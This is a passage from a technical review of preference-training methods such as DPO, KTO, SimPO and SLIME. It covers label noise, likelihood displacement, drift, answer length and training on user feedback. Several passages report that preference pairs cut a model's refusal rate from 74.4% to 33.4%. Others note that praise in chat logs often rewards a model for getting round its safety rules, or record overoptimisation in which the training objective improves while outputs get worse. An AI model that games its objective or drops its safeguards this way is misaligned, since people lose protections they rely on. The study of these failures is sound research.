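When 20% or more of the labels are flipped based on answer length, Dr.DPO ranks most pairs the wrong way round. A likely reason is that the policy can learn the pattern in these errors. The flipped pairs then have a low loss, and Dr.DPO gives less weight to the correct pairs that contradict them. KTO also ignores examples that the policy strongly contradicts, so it may have the same weakness. Its flattening curve does not protect it when users regularly reward long answers whether or not they are right.

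These flip tests compare DPO mainly with its own robust variants, so the case for KTO's robustness rests on its formula and on the sigmoid loss. A test of KTO and DPO on the same flipped labels would make that case much stronger. SimPO and BCO use DPO's −log σ curve, so there is no obvious reason to expect either to be robust. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) presents BCO's informative gradients as a strength, but they would also preserve the influence of a wrong label.

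Label noise could also undo KTO's tolerance of imbalance. Suppose 1,000 answers are good and 10,000 are bad, and 10% of each group gets the wrong label. The answers labelled good then include 900 good ones and 1,000 bad ones. If the total weights of the answers labelled good and bad are set at a ratio of 4 to 3, each answer labelled good gets a weight of about 6.4. The mislabelled bad answers then cancel roughly 70% of the training signal that should make bad answers less likely. The imbalance experiments added no label errors, so they don't test this.

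### Labels from code tests

A program's tests can label an answer without any human judgement. Nechnech and colleagues had each model write eight solutions to every programming problem, ran the tests, and kept up to one passing and one failing solution. They then compared DPO, KTO and their function-level version of KTO. These are the percentages of problems solved on two hard benchmarks:

| Model and benchmark | Before preference training | DPO | KTO | KTO with function labels |
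|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, BigCodeBench Hard | 5.4 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, BigCodeBench Hard | 10.1 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, BigCodeBench Hard | 10.8 | 11.5 | 12.2 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, LiveCodeBench | 5.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, LiveCodeBench | 10.0 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, LiveCodeBench | 12.7 | 12.7 | 12.7 | 13.1 |

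BigCodeBench Hard has 148 problems, so solving one more raises the score by about 0.7 points. KTO and DPO never differ by more than one problem on this benchmark. The function labels add one or two solved problems, which the paper reports as relative gains of up to 11.5%, but their advantage over ordinary KTO held across three random seeds.

The function labels look accurate. Replacing the functions marked wrong with reference versions made 74.9% of failing programs pass. Replacing randomly chosen functions fixed 32.9%, and replacing functions marked correct fixed 1.2%.

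Labels from an AI judge were much worse. GPT-5.4 mini agreed with the tests on 73% of functions overall, but on only 52.2% of passing functions, compared with 94.1% of failing ones. Training the 3-billion-parameter model on its labels lowered the scores. Mislabeling correct functions does so much damage because, with equal weights, KTO's loss would raise a correct function's probability about 52% of the time and lower it about 48% of the time, leaving almost no net effect.

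### Labels from factual checks

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MR-ALIGN*, labelled the reasoning of Qwen3-8B by checking whether its answers exactly matched known ones. They asked the model each question with its reasoning mode on and off. The reasoning output counted as good if only the answer with reasoning was right, and as bad if only that answer was wrong. The result had to hold in three separate samples, and filtering left 4,830 good examples and 2,143 bad ones.

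They trained three models and tested them on two sets of factual questions, NQ-Open and SciQ. The last column shows their own method, a version of KTO that changes the weight of each reasoning step according to how typical it is of good or bad examples. Scores are percentages of correct answers:

| Model and test | Before | SFT | KTO | Weighted KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, NQ-Open | 34.1 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 37.3 |
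| Qwen3-8B, SciQ | 67.1 | 68.2 | 69.3 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, NQ-Open | 29.9 | 28.5 | 29.2 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, SciQ | 68.4 | 65.8 | 66.5 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, NQ-Open | 2.9 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, SciQ | 13.6 | 36.1 | 28.5 | 39.6 |

Ordinary KTO raised or lowered the two Qwen models' scores by about two points or less. It helped the DeepSeek model a lot, but SFT helped more. That model started so low that much of the gain may come from learning to give short answers that match exactly. On LongFact, which scores the facts in long answers, Qwen3-8B started at 81.1 and reached 85.0 with SFT and 80.7 with KTO.

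Giving Qwen3-8B a search tool raised its NQ-Open score to 62.8%, far higher than any of this training did. Preference training can help a model use what it knows, but it's a poor way to add missing facts.

### Who wrote the answers

On-policy answers come from the model being trained, or a recent version of it. They contain mistakes the model actually makes, while answers from other sources may contain errors it would never make.

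The code experiments offer a direct comparison for single labels. Nechnech and colleagues found that adding answers DeepSeek-Coder hadn't written made it worse, so they trained it only on its own answers. For the two Qwen models, they kept about 5,000 reference solutions as additional examples labelled good. A larger Qwen model had rewritten those solutions, so their style was probably closer to that of the two smaller models.

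The factual tests give a weaker hint. Qwen3-8B, which wrote the training examples, improved slightly with KTO, while Qwen3-4B got slightly worse. These differences are small enough to be noise, and the DeepSeek model improved after training on answers it hadn't written.

Training on answers from other sources isn't always harmful. In the *Humanline* experiments, answers from a fixed dataset worked as well as freshly generated ones if they were fairly likely under the reference model, so an answer's probability may matter more than its source.

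The source of the answers affects SimPO differently from DPO. Suppose the preferred answer comes from another model and has an average log-probability of −2 per token under the policy, while the rejected answer comes from the policy and averages −1. With β at 2 and γ at 1, SimPO starts with a weight of 0.95 on this pair. If the policy's own answer were the preferred one, the weight would be 0.27. DPO starts at 0.5 in both cases because its log-ratios all start at zero. On data that mixes sources, SimPO therefore initially gives the most weight to pairs whose preferred answer is unlikely under the policy.

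The SimPO paper's experiments can't show whether this matters, because their Base and Instruct set-ups differed in both the starting model and the source of the answers.

### KTO on a diffusion language model

Jindal and colleagues used KTO to train a diffusion model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct. They used an estimated lower bound in place of each answer's exact log-probability. To estimate it, they masked random parts of the answer and measured how well the model filled them in, four or eight times per answer. They used the same random masks for the policy and the reference model so that some of the estimation error cancelled in the log-ratio.

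Training worked better with a reference point. Without one, the trained model won between 55.5% and 60.6% of comparisons with the original model, depending on β and the learning rate. Subtracting the batch's mean log-ratio as the reference point raised this to between 64.7% and 65.9%. These gains of 5 to 9 points are stronger evidence for having some reference point than the small drop in GSM8K from removing it in KTO's original tests.

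Training on UltraFeedback also raised the GSM8K score from 79.5% to 82.8% and changed the scores on four other tests by at most a point. A second AI judge gave nearly the same win rates as the first.

LLaDA-1.5, a version of the same model trained on about 350,000 preference pairs, won 57.2% of comparisons on kto-mix-14k and 60.3% on UltraFeedback, compared with 65.9% and 62.3% for KTO. The KTO models were trained on data from the same sources as the test prompts, while LLaDA-1.5 was trained on a different mix, so these results don't show that single labels are better.

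### What each method needs

The table covers KTO, SimPO, the DPO baseline and two alternatives. The entries for prior SFT are the least certain, because most experiments start from a fine-tuned model whether or not the loss requires one.

| | DPO | SimPO | ORPO | KTO | BCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data format | Pairs | Pairs | Pairs | Single labels | Single labels |
| Balance of good and bad | Equal by design | Equal by design | Equal by design | Any, with weights that bring the ratio to between 1 and 1.5 | Any, though its prompt weights assume equal numbers |
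| Minimum batch | One pair | One pair | One pair | Two answers in each microbatch, or one if z0 is set to zero | One answer, since a moving average supplies the shift |
| Reference model | Yes, but its log-probabilities can be stored | No | No | Yes, though a weaker version works without it | Yes |
| Prior SFT | Needed for best results | Used in all its inventors' main tests | Built into the loss, but a separate stage worked better | Optional for strong base models | Used in its inventors' tests |

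## Measurements of training stability

A loss that suits a team's data can still be unstable during training. Researchers use "stable" in at least four senses: results barely change with the method's settings, preferred answers stay likely, the model keeps its existing abilities, or answers stay a sensible length. A method can be stable in one sense but not another. For example, SimPO's best run on Llama-3-Instruct made answers slightly shorter but lowered the model's GSM8K score by about a quarter.

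### Sensitivity to settings

After the SimPO team released its Llama-3 models, users complained that the models had become worse at maths and general knowledge. Meng and colleagues responded by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct at lower learning rates, and also tried three rates on Gemma-2-9B-it. The scores below are percentages. The models saw no worked examples in the maths and knowledge tests, so most scores differ from those in earlier tables.

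| Model and learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO at 4e-7 | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO at 5e-7 | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO at 1e-6 | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, before SimPO | 51.1 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| SimPO at 6e-7 | 71.7 | 88.3 | 72.2 |
| SimPO at 8e-7 | 72.4 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
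| SimPO at 1e-6 | 71.0 | 87.4 | 71.5 |

On Llama-3, a learning rate of 5e-7 gives about two-thirds of the chat improvement and barely lowers the other scores. Doubling the rate adds nine points on AlpacaEval 2 but lowers GSM8K by nearly 20, so a team that tracked only the chat benchmark would choose the higher rate.

SimPO's lead over DPO also depends on this choice. The run at 1e-6 beat DPO by 53.7% to 48.2% on the pairs relabelled by the stronger reward model. At 5e-7, SimPO would have lost by 3.6 points. However, DPO's GSM8K score fell by 14 points in that comparison, so a gentler DPO run would probably have lost some chat performance as well.

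Gemma's scores hardly change across the three learning rates, though these rates cover a narrower range than Llama's. A learning rate that is safe for one model may therefore damage another of similar size.

An independent test on a much smaller model found a sharper limit on SimPO's learning rate. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, trained the one-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate of 1e-6, which is known to work for DPO, SimPO overoptimised at every target margin γ from 0 to 2, meaning that its training objective kept improving while its summaries got worse. The log-probabilities of the answers dropped steeply, and larger margins made the problem worse. SimPO performed much better at 2e-7, with margins from 0 to 1.

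The experiment used a single task and one training run per setting, so the exact learning-rate limit may not carry over. But the result is consistent with the Llama-3 runs, where SimPO was also very sensitive to the learning rate, and it suggests that removing the margin doesn't make a high rate safe.

DPO isn't reliably stable either. When Çağatan and Akgün tried it on Anthropic-HH, it failed to beat the SFT model and its results varied widely between runs, with both the official code and TRL. The 295-point Elo spread that Mahadik and colleagues measured also came from DPO.

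For KTO, Ethayarajh and colleagues varied β and the weight on good answers in their Zephyr experiment on UltraFeedback:

| KTO setting | GSM8K | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.1, λ_D = 1 (default) | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| β = 0.01 | 54.0 | 49.8 | 33.2 |
| β = 0.5 | 45.0 | 51.8 | 32.7 |
| λ_D = 0.75 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| λ_D = 1.33 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 |

Cutting β tenfold harms KTO's performance less than raising it fivefold, at least in arithmetic. *KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* recommends a range for λ_D that includes 1.33, but that value lowers the BBH score by seven points.

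These sweeps use different models and benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the three losses by sensitivity. They do show that the default settings aren't reliable for any of the three losses.

### How a margin grows while both answers become less likely

Preference training often makes good answers less likely even as the loss falls, although it is meant to make them more likely. Suppose a model can answer a question only with "No", "Never" or "Yes", and the training data rank "No" above "Never". The model gives each word a score, and each word's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. Say training leaves the score of "No" unchanged, lowers that of "Never" by 4 and raises that of "Yes" by 2.

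| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 85% | 53% | −0.46 |
| Never | 5% | 0.06% | −4.46 |
| Yes | 10% | 46% | +1.54 |

The log-ratios of "No" and "Never" now differ by 4 nats, which, with β at 0.1, has reduced the DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.51. Both responses have lost probability to "Yes", which is not in the training pair, even though the lower loss makes training appear to be working.

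Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They consider it benign if the lost probability goes to answers as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse answers.

They produced it in about the simplest setting possible. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one word whether it agreed. The researchers first fine-tuned three models on the preferred words, then trained each with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows some of the results, averaged over ten prompts:

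| Model | Preferred word | Other word | Starting probability of preferred word | Lowest during DPO | Some of the words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 85% | 1% | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 65% | 44% | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 98% | 39% | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 99% | 3% | Other forms of "yes" |

The last row has the largest fall in probability, but it is harmless because the model still agrees with the statement. The size of the fall is therefore a poor measure of the damage. The damage depends on which other answers gain the probability, and a log of the training answers' probabilities can't show that.

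Razin and colleagues trace the effect to how a model represents words. Each word has a vector, and the model scores a word by how well its vector matches the model's internal state. DPO moves that state along the difference between the preferred word's vector and the other's. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so subtracting one vector from the other removes that shared meaning, and the remainder can easily point towards "Yes".

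For whole answers, they measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Add up the model's internal vectors over all positions in the preferred answer to get a vector A, and do the same for the other answer to get B. Then

CHES = A · B − A · A.

If A is (3, 1), a rejected answer with B = (3, 2) scores 11 − 10 = 1, and one with B = (1, −2) scores 1 − 10 = −9. The first rejected answer is more similar to the preferred one, so training on that pair is more likely to lower the preferred answer's probability.

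Training on preference pairs can undo safety training. When Razin and colleagues used preference pairs to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on the SORRY-Bench benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the fall and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) also attributes the drop in probability to similarity between the paired answers. It reports that the probabilities of both answers fall sharply on test data as well as on training data. The drop also occurs with answers longer than one word.

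### Which losses are exposed

The main analysis by Razin and colleagues covers losses that depend only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, including DPO and IPO. An appendix extends it to SimPO and to losses with an SFT term.

SimPO's loss also depends only on the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities, so it can stay the same while both answers become less likely. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the loss is 0.69 if the preferred answer averages −0.6 nats per token and the other −1.1. It is also 0.69 at −2.0 and −2.5, where the preferred answer's tokens are typically a quarter as probable. As Meng and colleagues raised γ, the preferred answers became less likely.

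SimPO's low weight on pairs already past the target gap gives it some protection that DPO lacks. In the invented example, "No" starts 2.8 nats above "Never", so SimPO gives the pair an initial weight of 0.009, compared with 0.5 for DPO. This low weight doesn't help with pairs whose preferred answer starts less likely than the rejected one.

KTO has a separate loss for each answer, but near the reference point, its total loss on a pair split into one good and one bad example barely changes when both log-ratios fall together. With z0 at zero and β at 0.1, the total is 0.89 when the good answer's log-ratio is +5 and the bad answer's is +0.5. It is 0.90 when both are 10 lower, at −5 and −9.5. KTO's loss curve is nearly straight in this range, so the total depends almost entirely on the gap between the two log-ratios, as it does in DPO. At the very start of training, a step on both halves of a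 pair points in the same direction as DPO's.

KTO's separate terms start to matter once the bad answer has fallen a long way. Suppose the good answer's log-ratio is −10 and the bad answer's is −50. Leaving out the common factor β, the pushes on the two answers are:

| Loss | Upward push on the good answer | Downward push on the bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| KTO, with z0 at zero | 0.20 | 0.007 |
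| BCO, with its shift at the midpoint | 0.12 | 0.12 |

KTO has nearly stopped lowering the probability of the bad answer, but it still raises that of the good answer about 30 times as strongly, much as an SFT term would. This happens because KTO's reference point, z0, cannot go below zero. BCO also has separate terms for good and bad answers, but it loses this protection because its shift falls along with the answers' rewards. The batch average that Jindal and colleagues used as a reference point would have the same drawback.

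KTO should be better at recovering from displacement than at preventing it, but the recovery weakens if the good answer's probability falls too far, because KTO's push fades there too. KTO's inventors warn that both good and bad answers lose probability when the learning rate is too high, which confirms that displacement can happen under KTO. They add that if the reference model has already been through SFT, the probability of good answers may stay flat even in a run that is going well. This reasoning comes from the formulas, and tracking the good answers' log-probabilities under KTO and DPO on the same data would be a better test.

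### Drift without a reference model

SimPO has no term that keeps the policy near its starting point. Meng and colleagues measured how far the policy moved using the KL divergence on held-out preferred answers, and they describe SimPO's divergence as reasonably small. Raising β lowered the divergence for both SimPO and DPO, but more for DPO.

The SimPO paper attributes the method's stability to a small learning rate, varied training data and the tendency of large models to keep what they know. Of these, only the learning rate is really under the trainer's control in a given project, and the Llama-3 results show what happens when it is too high. Measurements on preferred answers show how the policy treats good text from the dataset, but could miss changes in what the policy writes by itself or in subjects the dataset doesn't cover.

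Smaller values of β raised AlpacaEval 2 scores on Mistral-Base even though they increased divergence from the reference model. Meng and colleagues suggest that a weak reference model may not be worth staying near. They also concede that SimPO, which has no penalty for drifting, could in principle reach a low loss while its answers degenerate, although they didn't see this in well-tuned runs.

Çağatan and Akgün offer a theory of what SimPO has in place of the reference model. They start from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which maximises

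average reward + α × entropy of the policy.

Entropy is minus the average log-probability of the policy's own answers, so it is high when the policy spreads its probability widely. The same steps as in DPO's derivation give a best policy of e^(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x), and therefore

r(x, y) = α log π_opt(y|x) + α log Z(x).

The Z(x) terms again cancel within a pair, leaving the contrastive part of CPO's loss with α in place of β. This is equivalent to SimPO's loss without length normalisation or a target margin.

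Length normalisation can almost be derived from the theory, although Çağatan and Akgün treat both it and the margin as practical additions. If the objective divides each answer's contribution to the entropy by its length, the implied reward becomes (β/|y|) × log π(y|x), plus β/|y| and a constant that depends only on the prompt. For the blue-sky pair with β = 2, the β/|y| terms are 0.04 and 0.10, small enough to ignore. The margin has no similar derivation.

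They then compared this length-normalised entropy bonus with the usual KL penalty in online reinforcement learning, where the policy writes new answers throughout training and a reward model scores them. They used Pythia models of three sizes and the Reddit summaries. At a learning rate of 1e-6, training with the KL penalty stayed stable at all three sizes, while the entropy bonus led to overoptimisation. At 1e-7, the models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters trained stably with the bonus, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model did not. Even at 5e-8, that model did not beat its SFT starting point.

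The smallest model did about as well at 1e-7 with the entropy bonus set to zero, so even the stable runs weren't evidence that the bonus helped.

An example shows why the KL penalty and the entropy term behave so differently. Suppose the policy drifts towards a garbled 50-token answer, with an average log-probability per token of −3 under the policy and −5 under the reference model. With a coefficient of 0.05, the KL penalty on that answer is 0.05 × 50 × (5 − 3) = 5. The entropy term, at the largest coefficient the researchers tried, gives it a bonus of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. This bonus is larger for less likely text, and an answer averaging −1.2 would get only 0.6.

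Reversing the sign, so that the objective penalised entropy, prevented the overoptimisation in the smallest model at 1e-6 for some coefficients. Neither this change nor limiting the size of each policy update prevented it in the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

These experiments are a reason to be careful with reference-free objectives in online training. They are weaker evidence about ordinary SimPO, which trains on a fixed set of answers, so the model can't raise its score during training by generating strange new text. Each run used one random seed, so the odd result at the middle size is hard to interpret.

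Çağatan and Akgün suspect that in offline training the reference model mainly supplies a margin, which SimPO's fixed γ can replace. In support, they show that the reference model's log-probability gap between paired answers stays in a fairly narrow range during DPO training. But they plot averages over batches, which hide differences between pairs. The gap for the blue-sky pair is −42.5 nats, while the gap for two equally likely answers is zero, and no single γ could replace both.

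The most direct remedy for drift is the SFT term that traded chat performance for arithmetic when the SimPO team added it. These are the fuller results, on the Llama-3-Instruct pairs from the stronger reward model:

| Test | SimPO | SimPO with an SFT term |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 53.7 | 41.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 47.5 | 36.5 |
| GSM8K, with worked examples | 55.7 | 64.1 |
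| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 63.9 | 60.5 |
| ARC (science questions) | 66.6 | 63.8 |
| MMLU | 66.5 | 66.7 |

The SFT term recovers about two-thirds of the GSM8K accuracy that SimPO lost from the original model's 68.7%. It also lowers chat performance and takes about 3 points off each of two other tests. Lowering the learning rate looks like a better trade-off. At 5e-7, SimPO without the SFT term reached 44.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and lost only 1.5 points on GSM8K, although that test used different prompts. A smaller weight on the SFT term might narrow the difference.

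### Answer length

DPO's rambling without prior SFT is the clearest case of length getting out of control, and KTO avoided most of it. After SFT, that advantage largely disappears. These are the average lengths of answers on AlpacaEval 2, in characters, from the SimPO team's four settings:

| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 914 | 1,676 | 1,082 | 1,920 |
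| DPO | 1,477 | 1,808 | 1,585 | 1,883 |
| KTO | 1,144 | 1,901 | 1,646 | 1,909 |
| SimPO | 1,868 | 2,193 | 1,795 | 1,825 |

KTO's answers are 23% shorter than DPO's on Mistral-Base but slightly longer on the other three models. SimPO's are the longest on every model except Llama-3-Instruct, and on Mistral-Base they are twice as long as before training.

The division by length in SimPO's loss can't stop the model from learning that people or judges prefer longer answers. On Mistral-Instruct, SimPO added 31% to answer length even though the paired answers had similar lengths, so a length bias in the pairs doesn't fully explain the increase.

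Meng and colleagues conclude that SimPO exploits length very little, partly because its answers on Arena-Hard are only around 5% longer than DPO's. But their figures range from 5% shorter on Llama-3-Instruct to 25% longer on Llama-3-Base. They also argue that correcting for length consistently raises SimPO's win rate. It does for three of the four models, but the rate for Mistral-Instruct drops from 34.8% to 32.1%. SimPO still has the highest corrected win rate on all four, so longer answers don't account for its lead on AlpacaEval 2. They would probably make SimPO more expensive to run on some models for a team that pays per token.

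### SLIME: a 2026 proposal to prevent these faults

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, propose a pairwise loss that needs no reference model and is meant to stop both answers from losing probability. It adds three terms. Write a and b for the average log-probabilities per token of the preferred answer and the other answer. With the settings they chose, the terms are:

- anchor: −0.1 × a
- floor: 0.1 × the average over the other answer's tokens of ( log(1 + e^(−log-probability − 1.25)) )^2.5
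- margin: max(0, 1.5 − (a − b)) × σ( −2.5 × (a − b − 1) )

The anchor is an SFT term that keeps the preferred answer likely. The floor penalises very low probabilities for tokens in the rejected answer, which may contain good grammar or reasoning. The margin term widens the gap between the answers and switches off when the gap reaches 1.5 nats per token.

In the blue-sky pair, a is −1.2 and b is −1.1. If all the one-liner's tokens are equally likely, the SLIME loss is about 1.65. The next table compares two ways of reaching a gap of 1.5 nats:

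| a and b | SimPO loss, β = 2 and γ = 1 | SLIME loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 and −1.1 (now) | 1.46 | 1.65 |
| −0.5 and −2.0 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| −3.0 and −4.5 | 0.13 | 2.26 |

SimPO's loss is the same whether the preferred answer becomes more or less likely. SLIME's loss is 12 times as high when both answers become less likely, so its formula addresses displacement of the training answers.

The evidence that this produces better models comes only from Afanasyev and Iov themselves. They fine-tuned three small models on a third of UltraFeedback and used the rest for preference training. The Arena-Hard scores below are win rates against an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model, and MT-Bench scores are out of 10:

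| Model and test | SFT only | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B, Arena-Hard | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 32.1 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma3-4B, Arena-Hard | 7.6 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |
| Llama3.2-3B, MT-Bench | 4.56 | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 |
| Qwen3-4B, MT-Bench | 5.40 | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 |
| Gemma3-4B, MT-Bench | 4.71 | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 |

On Arena-Hard, the differences between SLIME and DPO are within the margin of error. SLIME's lead is clearer on MT-Bench, but Meng and colleagues found that benchmark poor at separating methods.

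The most dramatic result is SimPO's collapse to 0.7 on Gemma3-4B, which Afanasyev and Iov interpret as a sign that SimPO made the model unlearn good answers. They infer this from the benchmark scores and do not report the probabilities of those answers. The same model scored higher than its SFT starting point on MT-Bench, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of ability.

The comparison also tested each competing method with only one set of hyperparameters. For SimPO, Afanasyev and Iov report a γ of 0.2 but no β, and the target gap depends on both. The gap would be a mild 0.1 nats if β were 2, but 2 nats if β were 0.1, which is well beyond anything SimPO's inventors used. SLIME has seven hyperparameters. Its exponent of 2.5 scored best of the five values tried on Gemma3-4B, on the same two benchmarks.

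Removing SLIME's anchor, its SFT term, lowers Gemma3-4B's MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, nearly the same as DPO's. Removing the floor lowers it only to 5.74. Most of SLIME's advantage in this test therefore seems to come from the SFT term, which CPO and ORPO already have.

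## Training on feedback from users

The main practical argument for KTO is that a deployed chatbot already collects good-or-bad labels. But in nearly all KTO experiments so far, the labels came from split preference pairs, numerical scores or automatic checks. Few researchers have trained on users' own behavior, and their results are much less encouraging.

### How user behaviour becomes a label

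| What the user does | Usual label | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Good or bad | Very few people click |
| Adds a heart | Good | The heart may just mean a friendly goodbye |
| Copies or shares the answer | Good | People copy facts more than conversation |
| Edits the answer | Original bad, edited version good | The edit may reflect personal taste |
| Asks again or rephrases | Bad | The first prompt may have been unclear |
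| Complains or corrects | Bad | The complaint may apply only to this user |
| Gives praise | Good | The praise may be for a harmful answer |

Some of these actions produce pairs of answers. An edit leaves two versions of one answer, and the user presumably prefers the later one, so a trainer could use DPO or SimPO. A retry also leaves two answers to the same prompt, but they form a preference pair only if the user shows which was better.

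A classifier first has to find the feedback in follow-up messages. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend extracted more than 170,000 pieces of feedback this way. They count praise as positive, and rephrased requests, corrections, bare complaints and requests for clarification as negative.

By that broad definition, feedback is very common. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. They drew 34 of these at random from WildChat, a log of people using GPT models for everyday tasks, and in 30 of them the user's second message contained feedback. Most of the feedback was negative. The other 75 conversations came from LMSYS, a log of people testing chatbots. They can't show how common feedback is because earlier researchers had selected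 them for containing it.

Finding the feedback automatically is harder. On the fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

Even a correctly detected complaint can make a poor training label. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Marking the first recipe as bad would teach the model to avoid a good answer. They used another model to judge which complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it classified only 47.9% that way. A human checker agreed with 86% of a sample of these classifications. If the 47.9% figure is roughly right, about half of these "bad" labels are unsuitable for training a general model, a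 far higher share than most of the label-flipping experiments tested.

### Who responds, and what silence means

Explicit reactions are rare. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) reports that about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a "Love" reaction, a heart that users add by pressing and holding a message.

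Neither the users who respond nor the answers they respond to are a random sample. Hearts are concentrated in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Liu and colleagues report that in both chat logs, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, partly because users praise a model for not refusing an improper request. Some of the praise in LMSYS came from users trying to get round the model's safety rules. KTO would treat the answers they praised as good, even though safety training tries to prevent such answers.

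Treating every answer without a reaction as bad would mislabel most of the good ones. Suppose a chatbot sends a million messages, satisfies the user with 80% of them and receives hearts on 0.1%, all from satisfied users. That gives 1,000 good labels and 999,000 bad ones, but 799,000 of the "bad" answers were fine. KTO's balancing rule would weight each heart roughly 1,000 to 1,500 times as heavily as each bad label, which evens out the totals but doesn't make the bad labels more accurate. The policy would mostly learn what separates answers that attract hearts from its ordinary answers.

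Throwing away the silent answers avoids these false labels, but then the model learns only from the kinds of conversation in which people react.

### Correcting for missing and selective labels

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a method called ImplicitRM in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*. It tries to use answers that users did not react to, without treating them as bad. For example, they assume that a user copies an answer only if the user is both satisfied with it and inclined to act.

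| | Inclined to act | Not inclined to act |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Copies | Silent |
| Dissatisfied | Silent | Silent |

A copied answer must belong in the top-left cell. An answer that gets no user feedback could belong in any of the other three, so the method estimates how likely each one is.

Write p for the estimated chance that the user is satisfied and q for the estimated chance that the user is inclined to act. The chance of silence is 1 − pq. By Bayes' rule, the three possibilities for a silent answer are then:

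- satisfied but not inclined to act: p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)
- dissatisfied and inclined to act: (1 − p)q / (1 − pq)
- dissatisfied and not inclined to act: (1 − p)(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose people are satisfied with 70% of answers to factual questions and 70% of replies in casual chat. They often copy factual answers, so q is 0.8 for those, but they rarely copy chat replies, so q is 0.05 there.

| A silent answer to | Satisfied, not inclined to act | Dissatisfied, inclined to act | Dissatisfied, not inclined to act |
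|---|---|---|---|
| A factual question | 32% | 55% | 14% |
| A casual remark | 69% | 2% | 30% |

Silence after a factual answer lowers the chance that the user was satisfied from 70% to 32%, but silence after casual chat barely changes that chance.

The method then trains a reward model to predict p. Write w for the chance that the user was satisfied, which is 1 for a copied answer, 0.32 for the silent factual answer and 0.69 for the silent chat answer. The loss is

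−w × log p − (1 − w) × log(1 − p).

Each answer that gets no feedback therefore counts as partly good and partly bad. A second network learns q in the same way, using the chance that the user was inclined to act. At each step, the trainer computes these probabilities from the current p and q, then holds them fixed while updating both networks.

Wang and colleagues prove that this loss equals, on average, the loss on users' true preferences, provided the estimated probabilities are correct. That condition is hard to meet because a log of copying shows only how often people copy, which is p × q. If 3.5% of chat answers are copied, p could be 0.7 and q 0.05, in which case most answers are good, or p could be 0.05 and q 0.7, in which case nearly all are bad. Telling these cases apart requires other data, such as a set of explicit ratings.

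The experiments don't settle whether this matters, because the feedback was simulated. The researchers took datasets with known ratings and hid some of the positive ones. The chance of acting depended on the true rating and not on the kind of prompt, so the simulation didn't reproduce the contrast between factual questions and casual chat that motivated the method. The scores below are R², the share of variation in the true labels that each reward model explains:

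| Dataset | Silence treated as bad | Best rival method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

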